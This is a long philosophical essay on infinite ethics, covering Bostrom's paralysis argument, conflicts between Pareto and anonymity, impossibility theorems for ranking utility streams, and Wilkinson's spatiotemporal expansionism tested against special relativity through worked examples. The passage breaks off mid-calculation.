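Bostrom argues that infinite totals threaten to make every choice morally indifferent. The argument has five premises.

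1. The world is "canonically infinite": for some positive value ε, infinitely many things are worth at least ε and infinitely many are worth −ε or less.
2. The value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, so such a world contains an infinite amount of good and an infinite amount of bad.
3. We can do only a finite amount of good or bad.
4. In the arithmetic of infinite cardinal numbers, adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves an infinite amount unchanged.
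5. The rightness of an act depends on whether it raises or lowers the value of the world.

If these are all true, nobody can change the amount of good or bad in the world, so ending world hunger and causing a famine are equally right. The minimum size ε is needed because infinitely many goods worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 1.

If there is any positive probability that the world is like this, the expected amounts of good and bad are infinite whatever we do. The argument also affects theories that aren't purely consequentialist. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, considers a choice between rescuing one person and rescuing five, where no rights or promises are involved. Many people who believe in rights would say we should save the five because that outcome contains more good. But if infinitely many other people have good lives either way, that outcome doesn't contain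 more good in the ordinary sense.

The cosmological premise requires an infinite universe with infinitely many valuable things in it. In 2011, Bostrom thought the universe was probably infinite, but called cosmology's conclusions tentative. Wilkinson cites two widely accepted models. In one, the universe settles into a stable state that lasts forever, and in the other, cosmic inflation produces infinitely many "bubble" universes beyond the part we can see. Both predict infinitely many copies of any small physical event that has value, such as a brain experiencing pleasure.

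These predictions extrapolate far beyond anything we can observe, and Wilkinson notes that nobody could confirm an infinite quantity by experiment. In the stable state, the valuable events would be brains that form by chance from random fluctuations. Sean Carroll, one of the physicists Wilkinson cites, has argued that we can't justifiably believe a theory on which most observers are of this kind. So the premise may be false, but only a confident argument against an infinite universe would reduce its probability to zero.

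A better reply is to subtract one outcome from the other for each person, then add up the differences, instead of comparing totals. In the rescue case, the difference is +1 for each of the five, −1 for the one, and 0 for everyone else, which adds up to +4 in any order. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed this approach in 1997. It works whenever an act affects only finitely many people or places, which premise 3 seems to guarantee.

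The difficulty returns if two options differ at infinitely many places. In one of Bostrom's examples, an immortal person can have daily welfare of 3, 2, 3, 2, … or of 4, 0, 4, 0, …. Subtracting the second life from the first gives daily differences of −1, +2, −1, +2, …. If we add these day by day, the total grows without limit, so the first life seems better. But if we take three odd-numbered days for every even-numbered one, each round adds −1 − 1 − 1 + 2 = −1, so the second life seems better. Days in one life have an obvious order, but people scattered over a universe do not.

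### Pareto against anonymity

If the order is arbitrary, a ranking of worlds shouldn't depend on it. The simplest way to ensure this is to require anonymity, which means that swapping welfare levels among people leaves a world equally good. In infinite worlds, anonymity conflicts with the strong Pareto principle, under which one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

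Imagine an endless street with a house at every whole number and one resident in each house.

| House | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| World B | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

World A is better than World B by strong Pareto, because it is better for the resident of house 0 and the same for everyone else. But moving every resident's welfare one house to the right turns A into B, so by anonymity the two worlds are equally good. This can't happen on a finite street, because the welfare that leaves the last house has to go to another house on the street.

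One could give up Pareto. Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero argued that even its weak form, which applies only when everyone is better off, is implausible in infinite worlds. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne defended it against their argument in *Infinite Utilitarianism* (2004). Most researchers have kept some form of Pareto and weakened anonymity instead.

Economists usually weaken anonymity to finite anonymity, which requires indifference only when finitely many people exchange their welfare. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) instead allows every rearrangement but applies it to both worlds at once. Under this condition, called permutation invariance, if w is at least as good as v, it must remain so after we rearrange both in the same way. World A remains better than World B however we reassign the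 houses in both, so the condition does not conflict with Pareto. This is also the form of invariance that matters for reference frames, because a change of frame relabels both histories together.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

The theorems about finite anonymity concern streams, which are infinite sequences of numbers giving the welfare of each generation in turn. The question is whether a ranking of streams can be complete and transitive while satisfying finite anonymity and Pareto. A complete ranking compares every pair of streams, and a transitive one puts x above z whenever it puts x above y and y above z.

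Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no such ranking is continuous. A ranking is continuous if, whenever a sequence of streams that are each at least as good as y converges uniformly to x, x is also at least as good as y. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that none of them can be represented numerically, even discontinuously, so no function can give every stream a real number such that better streams always get higher numbers.

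Svensson's proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians make infinitely many choices without giving a rule for them. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that this is unavoidable. For streams of numbers between 0 and 1, even weak Pareto makes the ranking non-measurable, so there is no well-defined probability that one randomly drawn stream ranks at least as high as another. So nobody can prove that such a ranking exists from the standard axioms of set theory with only the weaker axiom of dependent choice, which is enough for almost all of economics. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a specific ranking and prove that it meets the conditions.

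*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) reaches a similar result for streams that contain only 0s and 1s. Its version of Pareto requires strict improvement only when infinitely many generations gain and none loses. A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has infinite subsets both inside and outside the collection. Proving that such a collection exists also requires more than dependent choice.

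Lauwers's proof cuts time into blocks at an infinite set of dates and compares two streams. Generations in the odd-numbered blocks have welfare 1 in the first stream, and those in the even-numbered blocks have welfare 1 in the second. Removing the first cut swaps the two streams, except in one finite block. Any set of dates for which the second stream ranks higher therefore has a subset for which the first ranks higher. Lauwers shows that the reverse also holds, by removing other cuts. The sets of dates for which the second stream ranks higher thus form a non-Ramsey set.

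Zame had also claimed that almost all pairs of streams must lack a strict ranking. In *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) refuted this by adapting Svensson's proof to give a complete ranking in which almost every pair is strictly ranked. Zame's other theorems still hold, and the new ranking also depends on the axiom of choice. An explicit rule that provably satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity must therefore leave some pairs unranked.

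### How much each invariance demand leaves open

Invariance under a larger group of transformations is a stronger requirement. The largest group consists of all permutations of locations. It contains the distance-preserving motions, which on the street are shifts (translations) and reflections. The shifts alone form a smaller group, and so do the finite permutations. Neither of these two groups contains the other, because a shift moves every house and a finite permutation moves only finitely many.

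Suppose a transitive ranking satisfies strong Pareto and is invariant when we apply the same transformation to both worlds in a pair. The table shows what these conditions allow for three pairs of worlds. In each world, the residents named have welfare 1 and everyone else has 0.

| Transformations | Even houses or odd houses | Houses right of 0 or left of 0 | All but every 100th house, or only every 100th |
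|---|---|---|---|
| All permutations | incomparable | incomparable | incomparable |
| Shifts and reflections | tie or incomparable | incomparable | strict ranking possible |
| Shifts only | tie or incomparable | strict ranking possible | strict ranking possible |
| Finite permutations | strict ranking possible | strict ranking possible | strict ranking possible |

The entry for the right and left halves under reflections shows how the proofs work. Reflecting the street about house 0 exchanges the two worlds, so neither can be better. Suppose they tie. Removing the welfare at house 1 then makes the right-hand world worse than the left-hand one. But reflecting about the point midway between houses 0 and 1 exchanges this reduced world with the left-hand one, so the left-hand world must also be worse, which is a contradiction. The original worlds must therefore be incomparable. With shifts alone,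 a rule could consistently give priority to whatever happens far to the right.

In the last column, a rule that prefers the greater long-run proportion of happy houses, and applies Pareto when the proportions are equal, is invariant under shifts and reflections but not under all permutations, because some permutations change the proportion. Adding boosts to the motions of spacetime enlarges the group again, which can make more pairs incomparable but never fewer.

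Requiring indifference between a world and its rearranged copy changes the order of strength. Indifference to a single shift conflicts with Pareto, as worlds A and B show, but indifference to finite permutations doesn't. Indifference to some infinite rearrangements is also compatible with Pareto. For example, swapping each odd-numbered generation with the next one can't produce a strictly better stream, because every gain comes with an equal loss in the neighbouring generation. Lauwers's "fixed step anonymity" allows all shuffles within blocks of some fixed length, so 1, 0, 1, 0, … ties with 0, 1, 0, 1, …. But Lauwers found in *Ordering infinite utility streams* (2009) that even the largest groups of rearrangements that return every location to its place after finitely many repetitions involve ultrafilters.

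### The largest ranking that ignores position

We can say exactly how much of a ranking is left under invariance to all permutations. Goodman and Lederman study a rule they call the Sum Preorder, which compares world w with world v by subtracting v from w person by person and adding the differences. World w is at least as good as v if the sum is zero or more, or positively infinite, in every order of addition.

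If each person has welfare 0 or 1, the Sum Preorder is the largest ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and permutation invariance, so any other ranking that satisfies both can compare only pairs of worlds that the Sum Preorder already compares. Saving five people is better than saving one, because the differences in welfare add up to +4. But two worlds are incomparable if each is better for infinitely many people, even if 99 people are better off in the first for every one who is better off in the second.

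The result extends to any finite number of welfare levels in each world if we add a condition called Quasi-Independence. This condition requires that if w is at least as good as v, then mixing w with a third world u is at least as good as mixing v with u in the same proportions. An equal mixture of w and u, for example, gives each person half their welfare in w plus half their welfare in u. Someone who cares about equality could reject this condition, because mixing can reduce inequality more for one pair of worlds than for another.

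The theorem fails without Quasi-Independence. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare 2 in the first world and 0 in the second, while infinitely many others have 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A rule can favour the first world without considering anyone's position, because each gain is 2 and each loss is only 1. With infinitely many welfare levels in a world, the Sum Preorder isn't the largest ranking even under all three conditions. Goodman and Lederman leave open whether a largest one exists.

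### The case for using position

*Infinite Utility* (Jonsson 2021) describes a clinic that treats one patient a day for ever. It must choose between a treatment that works with probability 0.9 and one that works with probability 0.1. The first is surely better. But if the results are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance each day that the second treatment would succeed where the first would fail. With probability 1 this happens on infinitely many days, so the two outcomes are incomparable under permutation invariance. Jonsson and Peterson pointed out in 2020 that one act is then better than another even though it has no chance of bringing about a better outcome.

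Wilkinson reaches a similar conclusion from a case where an infinite line of people faces a firing squad, and we can let either every second person die or every fifth. Wilkinson assumes that a ranking depends only on the qualities of worlds, not on who is who, and that any person could have stood anywhere in the line. We can then rearrange the people to create copies of the two outcomes for which Pareto over persons contradicts any ranking of the originals. Amanda Askell used this kind of argument in her 2018 thesis and accepted that such worlds are incomparable. Wilkinson instead rejects Pareto over persons, because a moral theory should at least rank the outcomes of choices people actually face.

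The number of real choices this affects depends on how far our influence reaches. Jonsson quotes Hilary Greaves's observation that even helping someone across a road changes who is born later, and changes more identities with each generation. If this goes on forever, almost every act affects infinitely many people, so premise 3 of the paralysis argument is false and the Sum Preorder leaves almost every pair of options incomparable. If our effects eventually die out, the Sum Preorder is enough and we don't need to use position. The case for using position therefore requires that our effects never die out, as well as that the universe is infinite.

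A defender of Pareto over persons can also deny that people could have lived at any place or time. Parfit held that a person would never have existed if they hadn't been conceived within about a month of when they actually were. Jonsson notes that the rearranged worlds are then impossible, because they would move some people arbitrarily far in time. This reply keeps the ranking of the clinic's outcomes free of contradiction, but we still need a principle for deciding which outcome is better.

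Positions in spacetime supply an order for adding up value. Deaths at every fifth place are less dense than deaths at every second place, and we can compare these densities even when both numbers of deaths are infinite. Expansionism sums value over ever larger regions of spacetime, while Cesàro averages use the proportion of deaths among the first n people.

Critics object that letting position matter isn't impartial. Wilkinson replies that these rules can still satisfy finite anonymity, so unlike discounting, they don't count anyone's welfare for less because of where they live. Impartiality requires indifference between equally large groups of beneficiaries, but there are several ways to measure the size of an infinite group. If two groups were equal whenever we could pair off their members, a group of every second person would be the same size as a group of every fifth person, which Wilkinson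 denies.

The reply assumes that density is well defined. *Infinite aggregation* treats spacetime as Euclidean, so all observers agree on the distance between two events, and leaves relativity for later work. If observers disagree about distances, a rule that uses distances and dates to compare otherwise incomparable worlds may become frame dependent.

### People as the bearers of value

The main opposing view is that people matter, not places or times. James Cain showed in 1995 how much the two views' conclusions can differ. In Jonsson's version of Cain's example, a new person is born in each period and lives for two periods, the first bad and the second good.

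| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | … | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −2 | 4 | | | | 2 |
| Person 2 | | −8 | 16 | | | 8 |
| Person 3 | | | −32 | 64 | | 32 |
| … | | | | … | | … |
| Total for the period | −2 | −4 | −16 | −64 | … | |

If we add up welfare life by life, every total is positive and the sum grows without limit, but if we add it up period by period, every total is negative and the sum falls without limit. Every life in this world is worth living, yet by Pareto over times the world is worse than one in which everyone always has welfare 0. Askell gives priority to people over times on the grounds that ethics "is not particularly concerned with the pattern of utility across spacetime".

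Wilkinson accepts the counterintuitive verdict because he thinks widespread incomparability is worse. The example depends on the amounts of pain and pleasure growing. If every life had −1 in its first period and +2 in its second, each period after the first would total +1, and the two ways of adding would give the same verdict.

Jonsson proposes a compromise in which value belongs to "people at times", meaning whoever is born at a given time, regardless of identity. Each life in Cain's case then counts as a whole, so the world is good. The clinic's patients have an order, so the better treatment can lead to a better outcome. The compromise also handles the choice of a society that could conserve a natural resource, giving each generation a welfare of 2 for ever, or use it up, giving two generations 2.1 and all later ones 1. A ranking based on people at times can place conservation higher,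 but one based on individuals can't, because almost nobody would exist in both futures.

In Jonsson's framework, people are born one after another. If they all live on one planet, all observers agree on the order of births. But if they are scattered across space, the order can depend on the reference frame, so identifying people by their time of birth would require choosing a clock, just as adding by date does.

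Others conclude that the problem is impersonal consequentialism, the view that right action depends on an impartial ranking of outcomes. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* raises the possibility that we should reject this view, then turns to proposed repairs. Wilkinson allows that if the repairs fail, we may have a strong argument for discounting or for views that give less weight to people whose existence depends on our choice. Discounting by date would bring back the frame dependence that already arises in finite worlds.

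A deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, has another response. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that a deontologist might agree that one murder is better than five and still hold that we ought not to commit one to prevent five. A prohibition on murder doesn't depend on ranking infinite worlds, so it still applies even if almost all outcomes are incomparable. But it doesn't settle which treatment the clinic should choose, since neither choice breaks a prohibition. A deontologist could appeal to each patient's own chance of recovery, which is nine times higher with the better treatment, without adding anything up.

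## Summing over expanding regions when time is relative

In 1993, Peter Vallentyne proposed adding up value by date so that utilitarianism could compare acts whose total value is infinite. Under his proposal, act A produces more value than act B if there is a time after which A's running total is always higher than B's. Suppose A yields 1 unit a year for four years and 2 a year from then on, while B yields 3 a year for four years and 1 a year from then on. After four years B leads by 12 to 4. A catches up in year 12 and leads from year 13 onwards, so A is better, although both acts produce infinite value.

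### Adding by date

The conflict between adding by period and adding by person counts against Vallentyne's rule. In *Infinite Utility*, Cain (1995) imagined immortal people who stay in fixed places throughout an infinite space, and a sphere whose diameter grows by a foot a year. We can choose whether people are happy inside the sphere and suffer outside it, or the reverse. The sphere eventually reaches everyone, so the happiness should be inside. But only finitely many people are inside at any date, so the rule puts the happiness outside, and everyone gets at most a finite period of it before suffering forever.

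Cain allowed that the rule might still be useful where adding up the welfare in each person's life doesn't decide between the options. If the people around the sphere live for only eighty years each, infinitely many have good lives and infinitely many have bad lives whichever option we choose. Even so, it seems better to confine the suffering to the sphere. But he noticed that the rule needs a reference frame, and gave an example in which two frames lead to opposite verdicts.

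Suppose an act would start two endless series of events, C₁, C₂, C₃, … and D₁, D₂, D₃, …. Each C is worth +1, D₁ is worth −½ and every later D is worth −1. Cain specified only the order of the events, but we can give them coordinates that fit. Let the Ds happen on one planet and the Cs on another, two light-years away and at rest relative to the first. In the planets' frame, Dᵢ happens in year i at x = 0, and Cᵢ in year i at x = 2. In a frame moving at half the speed of light from the C planet toward the D planet (velocity −0.5), an event's date is 1.155 × (t + 0.5x), so Dᵢ happens at 1.155i and Cᵢ at 1.155(i + 1), the same time as the next D.

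| | First date | Second date | Third date | Fourth date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the planets' frame | C₁, D₁ | C₂, D₂ | C₃, D₃ | C₄, D₄ |
| Running total | +½ | +½ | +½ | +½ |
| Events in the moving frame | D₁ | C₁, D₂ | C₂, D₃ | C₃, D₄ |
| Running total | −½ | −½ | −½ | −½ |

If the agent doesn't act, neither series happens and the total stays at 0. The act is therefore right in the planets' frame and wrong in the moving frame. Observers agree on the order of events within each series and disagree only about how the two series interleave.

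In a frame that moves in the same direction at any speed below 0.5, however small, the rule gives no verdict, because each C falls between two Ds and the running total alternates between −½ and +½ forever. Counting only what the agent can affect does not help, because an agent midway between the planets a year before the first events can send a signal that reaches all the events in time.

Cain ended with the suggestion that Vallentyne's rule perhaps applies only when it gives the same result in every frame.

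### Expanding over space and time

In 1997, Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan replaced the running total over dates with a running total over growing regions. Their principle could use any natural arrangement of the things that carry value. Wilkinson argues in *Infinite aggregation* that the arrangement should be these things' positions in spacetime. A finite region of spacetime can hold only a finite amount of pleasure or pain. If we instead arranged people by height, starting at 170 centimetres and working outwards, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many people between 169 and 171 centimetres, so the running total would be infinite or undefined from the start.

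Wilkinson's version is called spatiotemporal expansionism. We pick a starting point p and add up the value within a distance r of it in each of two worlds. World Wₐ is better than world W_b if, for every starting point p, there is a radius r′ such that

Σ (Vₐ(x) − V_b(x)) > 0 for all r > r′,

where the sum runs over all points x with d(x, p) ≤ r, and

d² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² + Δt².

The worlds are equally good if, for every starting point, the sum is 0 for all large enough r.

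In an example from Vallentyne and Kagan, one world has a single row of happy lives stretching across space at t = 0, one life per light-year. The other has a row like this every year from t = 1 onwards. If space has one dimension and the region expands from the middle of the t = 0 row, the first world has 5 lives within a radius of 2 and the second has 4. At a radius of 3 the counts are 7 and 11, and at a radius of 10 they are 21 and 148. The second world also overtakes the first from any other starting point, so it is better, even though both worlds contain infinitely many happy lives.

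Requiring every starting point to agree avoids the need for a centre. Ord also integrates value over expanding regions of space, which gives infinite worlds hyperreal totals, but his regions grow from one fixed origin. He notes that physical space is widely thought to have no privileged origin, and that his method would need much more development to work in a relativistic universe.

Expansionism defines distance using Δt and Δx, which both depend on the frame. In the example of the rows, the choice of frame doesn't affect the comparison, because one world has far more lives than the other however we draw the regions. It matters when the worlds have equally dense value in different places.

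### A planet set in motion

Wilkinson's main test case is a planet called Erid, where people will live identical happy lives at regular intervals for ever. A traveller can fly past or stop. If she stops, her spacecraft slightly disturbs the motion of Erid's star and planets, so the whole system drifts away at a constant speed. This makes no one better or worse off, so Wilkinson thinks the two outcomes are equally good.

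Suppose that one life occurs per year of Erid's own time, and that each life is an event worth +1. If we use Newton's physics and exaggerate the drift to three quarters of the speed of light, the life in year n happens at t = n and x = 0 on the stationary Erid, and at t = n and x = 0.75n on the moving one. Its distance from the moment of the visit is n in the first case and n√(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25n in the second. A region with a radius of 100 therefore contains 100 lives if Erid is stationary and 80 if it moves. The gap keeps growing as the region expands, whichever point it expands from, so expansionism implies that it is worse for Erid to move. A slower drift only delays this. At 30 kilometres per second, the stationary Erid's total becomes permanently higher after about 200 million years.

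The people on the moving Erid can treat themselves as at rest. In their frame, the Erid left behind drifts, and a region with a radius of 100 contains 100 of their own lives and 80 from the other Erid. By the same rule, they conclude that the visit was an improvement. No mechanical experiment can show which planet is really at rest, so expansionism requires a choice of frame even in Newton's physics.

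Special relativity makes the disagreement larger. At 0.8 times the speed of light, γ is 5/3, so the life in year n on the moving Erid happens at t = 1.667n and x = 1.333n, at a distance of 2.13n. A radius of 100 then includes 100 lives on the stationary Erid and 46 on the moving one. In the other frame, the numbers are reversed.

One quick solution Wilkinson considers is to let the verdict depend on the judge's velocity, which he finds absurd. He accepts that facts about a person may affect what they ought to do, but not which outcome is better. Agents who accelerate raise a further problem. If the regions also depended on acceleration, larger ones wouldn't always contain smaller ones, and together they might never cover all of spacetime, so value in the uncovered parts would never count.

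Cain's alternative is to call one world better than another only if all frames agree. Observers disagree about Erid at any drift speed above zero, so the two outcomes would be incomparable. Wilkinson thinks a theory that can't rank such an ordinary pair of outcomes is seriously inadequate.

*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* adds the option of calling the worlds equally good whenever frames disagree, but rejects it because it makes indifference intransitive. Suppose, for example, that we add one happy life to the outcome in which Erid moves. Frames still disagree about whether that outcome is better than the one in which Erid stays, because one life can't reverse a gap that grows without limit. Both versions of the outcome in which Erid moves therefore tie with the one in which Erid stays, yet every observer agrees that the version with the extra life is better than the version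 without it. Someone willing to swap tied outcomes could be led from the better version to the worse one.

Goodman and Lederman's Sum Preorder ranks the outcomes as equally good, because no Eridian is better off in one than in the other. Wilkinson can't simply adopt this ranking, because he has given up Pareto over persons to rank cases like the line of people facing a firing squad. In *Infinite aggregation*, he considers following Pareto over persons wherever it doesn't conflict with Pareto over positions, and finds that this brings the incomparability back. He therefore needs regions on which all observers agree.

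### Double light cones

Wilkinson discusses two proposals for such regions from Arntzenius (2014), *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*. One of them, which Arntzenius credits to Cian Dorr, builds the regions from light cones. Two points, one in the other's future, define each region. It contains every point that a signal from the earlier point can reach and from which a signal can reach the later one. On a diagram with one dimension of space, the region is a diamond with the two points at its top and bottom. We enlarge it by moving those points further apart.

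All observers agree on which events lie between two given endpoints, but they won't choose the same endpoints. Suppose we place the endpoints on the path of the stationary Erid, T years before and T years after the traveller's visit. An event is inside the diamond between them if |t| + |x| is at most T. For the life in year n, this sum is n on the stationary Erid and 1.667n + 1.333n = 3n on the moving one. A diamond with T = 99 therefore contains 99 lives if Erid stays and 33 if it moves. If we place the endpoints on the path of the moving Erid instead, the diamond contains 33 lives if Erid stays and 99 if it moves.

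A pair of endpoints determines the velocity of a steady trip from one to the other. So choosing a frame now means choosing endpoints, and Wilkinson finds no non-arbitrary way to choose them.

### Regions of constant interval

The other proposal replaces d with the spacetime interval s. A region then consists of all points for which the absolute value of s² is at most some number r. This is possible only because relativity mixes space and time. Newtonian physics has no single distance between events that is positive for all distinct events and the same in every frame.

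If we start the growing region at the traveller's visit, the life in year n is at proper time n from the visit on both Erids. Each life on the moving planet therefore enters the region at the same stage as its counterpart on the stationary one. The difference between the worlds is 0 at every stage, so they come out equally good.

But each region extends forever along the light cone. At a late time t, the region |s²| ≤ r is a spherical shell with radius about t and thickness about r/t. Its volume is about 4πt² × r/t = 4πrt, so as t increases, the shell gets thinner but its volume grows without limit. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* mistakenly states that these regions have finite volume, an error Wilkinson's later paper doesn't repeat.

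A region of infinite volume can contain infinite value. Wilkinson gives the example of a choice between two worlds, Right and Left. In Right, a series of good events lies along a light ray going right from the starting point, and in Left the same series lies along a light ray going left. All these events are at interval 0 from the starting point, so even the smallest region contains all of them, and the difference in value between the worlds is infinity minus infinity.

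Wilkinson argues that almost every real choice may resemble this odd arrangement, since the effects of our actions could spread through our whole future light cone and never die out.

### Relativistic expansionism

Wilkinson keeps the interval but changes which starting points count. For each starting point p, let

D(p, r) = Σ (Vₐ(x) − V_b(x)),

where the sum runs over all points x with |s²(x, p)| ≤ r. His rule, relativistic spatiotemporal expansionism, has two parts:

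- Wₐ is better than W_b if, for some starting point p, D(p, r) is finite and positive for all r beyond some r′, and there is no starting point for which it is finite and negative for all r beyond some r′.
- Wₐ and W_b are equally good if, for some starting point p, D(p, r) is 0 for all r beyond some r′, and there is no starting point for which it stays positive or stays negative.

Ordinary expansionism requires every starting point to yield the same ranking. This version requires only that one starting point yields a ranking and no other yields a conflicting one, so starting points for which the sum is infinite or undefined can't prevent a ranking.

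The rule would be useless if all starting points were like that. Wilkinson shows that a starting point in the agent's past avoids the problem. Events outside the agent's future light cone cancel, so only the part of each region inside the cone needs to have finite volume.

We can prove this with a little algebra. Let the agent be at point a, and let p lie strictly inside a's past light cone. There is a frame in which p and a are in the same place, with p at time 0 and a at a later time b. Consider a point at time t, at distance R from that place. If the point is in a's future light cone, light from a can reach it, so

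t − R ≥ b.

If it is also within proper time T of p, then t² − R² ≤ T². Since t² − R² = (t − R)(t + R), and the first factor is at least b, it follows that

t + R ≤ T²/b.

So the overlap of the region and the cone is bounded in both time and space, and its volume is finite. Wilkinson's own proof is geometric. The edge of the region gets ever closer to the edge of *p*'s light cone, while light rays from *a* run parallel to the cone's edge at a fixed distance, so they must cross the edge of the region.

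The bound depends on how far p is before the agent. If T is ten years, the overlap reaches out to 49.5 light-years when p is one year before the agent, and to almost 5,000 when p is a hundredth of a year before. If p is the agent's own position, b is 0 and there is no bound. The proof also fails if p is on the surface of the past light cone, because a light ray from p through the agent continues forever at interval 0 from p.

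To get from finite volume to finite value, Wilkinson also assumes that a bounded region can contain only finite value, since each experience of pleasure needs some minimum volume of brain and some minimum time. Counting an immortal's whole life as one event would violate this assumption, but we can divide such a life into shorter events.

Cancelling everything outside our future light cone also requires an assumption about value. Pivato points out in *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* that we can ignore people outside the cone only if the ranking of what happens inside it doesn't depend on what happens outside. This holds for a rule that adds up differences point by point. Someone who cares about inequality among all people everywhere could reject this assumption, because whether a benefit reduces inequality depends on how well off everyone else is.

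The problem with Right and Left goes away if the region starts from a point one year before the agent. Suppose the agent is at t = 0 and x = 0, and each world has one good event per year along its ray. The event in year n is at t = n and x = n in Right, and at t = n and x = −n in Left. Measured from the agent's position a year earlier, the squared proper time to that event is (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1 in both worlds. A region that extends to a proper time of ten years therefore contains 49 events in each world, and the difference between the worlds is 0 at every stage of the expansion.

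### Curved spacetime

In general relativity, matter and radiation curve spacetime, so the formula for s² no longer gives the interval between distant events. The metric g of a curved spacetime gives the interval between neighbouring points. Wilkinson proposes adding up these intervals along a straight line between two points, taking the lowest total if there are several, and using the result in place of s.

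He works through the spacetime around a single massive body without charge or rotation, which closely approximates conditions near the Earth. Gravity skews the regions, but all observers still agree on them, and he says a more complicated version of his proof shows their overlap with the agent's future light cone is finite. He offers no proof for an expanding universe, rotating or charged bodies, or the nearly empty universe of the far future, and calls it speculation that the rule will work in these cases. He suspects it fails in spacetimes where a path can lead back to its own past, but sets these aside as too exotic.

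Gravity causes another difficulty because an act that moves matter also changes the curvature of spacetime, so a point in one outcome may have no counterpart in the other, or several. Wilkinson starts from a point that is the same in both outcomes because it lies outside the agent's future light cone. He gives a missing counterpart the value 0 and counts multiple counterparts together. He thinks this is harmless because the rule depends only on the total difference within each region.

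The problem may not arise if our influence is limited. Wilkinson notes that, according to inflationary cosmology, the universe may be infinite while only a finite volume of it lies in our causal future. We could then change value at only finitely many places, and a simple sum of the differences would be enough. This wouldn't help someone who also considers what her choice indicates about the choices of distant people she can't influence.

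### Starting points and velocities

Relativistic expansionism works well when everything at stake happens on one planet, as in the clinic with its endless line of patients. The patients come in the same order in every frame, and a region that grows from any starting point eventually includes them one after another. The better treatment's lead grows without limit, so its outcome is better.

Starting points can disagree when value is on different paths. Wilkinson says that no starting point contradicts the verdict that Right and Left are equally good, but a short calculation gives a different result. Start a year before the agent, as above, but half a light-year to the left, at t = −1 and x = −0.5. The squared proper time to the event in year n is now

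(n + 1)² − (n + 0.5)² = n + 0.75 in Right,

(n + 1)² − (n − 0.5)² = 3n + 0.75 in Left.

Within ten years of proper time there are 99 events in Right and 33 in Left, and Right's lead keeps growing. If we start half a light-year to the right instead, Left leads by 66. Both starting points are inside the agent's past light cone, so both sums are finite at every stage. By the definition, neither world is better and they aren't equally good, so the rule doesn't rank them in the case it was meant to solve.

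The same is true of Erid. Wilkinson says that the difference is 0 at every stage if we start from the visit and eventually 0 if we start anywhere else. But suppose we start three years before the visit on the stationary Erid's path. Its lives are then at proper times of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, … years from the starting point. If Erid moves at 0.8 of the speed of light, the life in year n is at √(n² + 10n + 9) years, which gives 4.5, 5.7, 6.9, 8.1, 9.2, …. The delay grows to almost two years. From a proper time of 7 years onwards, the moving Erid is always behind by one or two lives, so it is worse for Erid to move. If we instead start three years before the visit on the backward extension of the moving Erid's path, it is better for Erid to move, by the same margin.

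The result again depends on a velocity, as it did with the double light cones. Any starting point in the agent's past defines one, namely the constant velocity needed to travel from that point to the agent. The agent's own position doesn't define a velocity, but a region that starts there can contain infinite value. An agent could start from a point on her own past path, but the verdict would then depend on how fast she had been travelling, and Wilkinson rejects that kind of relativity.

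Wilkinson acknowledges that relativistic expansionism is sometimes intransitive and suggests a stronger rule from his earlier work as a remedy. That rule uses the area under the graph of the running difference between two worlds. One world is better if the area grows without limit, and the worlds are equally good if it stays within fixed bounds. This gives sensible verdicts when one world's lead keeps vanishing over shorter and shorter intervals. But different starting points still give conflicting verdicts about Erid, because the difference is never smaller than one life and so adds at least one unit of area for every unit of distance.

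We might still hope for a better rule on which moving Erid is neutral, as Wilkinson's intuition suggests. The twin paradox shows that such a rule can't be transitive if it ranks worlds by the value at each position. Compare four outcomes:

1. Erid stays where it is.
2. A visitor sets it moving at 0.8 of the speed of light, and it goes on for ever.
3. It moves away as before, but ten years later by the home clock another visitor turns it round, and it moves back past its old position and on for ever.
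4. It turns round as before, but a third visitor stops it when it gets home, and it stays there.

The only change from each outcome to the next is that a visitor alters Erid's velocity, so if such changes are neutral, all four outcomes are equally good. In the fourth, Erid gets home in year 20 by the home clock, but its own clock has advanced only twelve years, so it has had twelve lives by then, compared with twenty in the first. From year 21 on, the same lives happen at the same places and times in both. The two outcomes differ at finitely many positions, and the first has eight more lives on net, so every observer who adds up the differences will call it better.

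No Eridian misses out in the fourth outcome, since the thirteenth life now happens in year 21 and the others follow. The intuition that the visits are neutral comes from counting people, as the Sum Preorder does, and a rule that counts positions can't treat all three changes as neutral. Wilkinson can accept this consequence. He already holds that positions matter more than persons when the two conflict, and one could argue that the intuition about Erid is less important than being able to rank the clinic's outcomes. But the consequence weakens his case against rules that leave Erid unranked, because the tie he expected isn't available.

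With Erid, the starting points above disagree by only one or two lives. The disagreement can also grow without limit in a case where no single path is special. Suppose ships leave one event in all directions and at all speeds below the speed of light. They are spread evenly over velocities, meaning that the passengers on every ship see the same distribution of other ships around them. This requires infinitely many ships, most of them very fast. Each ship founds a settlement when its own clock reads ten years. In one world, a settlement flourishes if its ship's velocity had any rightward component, and in the other, if it had any leftward component. Subtracting the second world from the first gives +1 for each settlement in the right half of velocity space and −1 for each in the left half.

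If we start from the launch, all the settlements are ten years of proper time away and enter the region together, so the difference is undefined. Now start one year before the launch, on the path of a traveller who moves steadily and reaches the launch site just as the ships leave. The squared proper time to a settlement is

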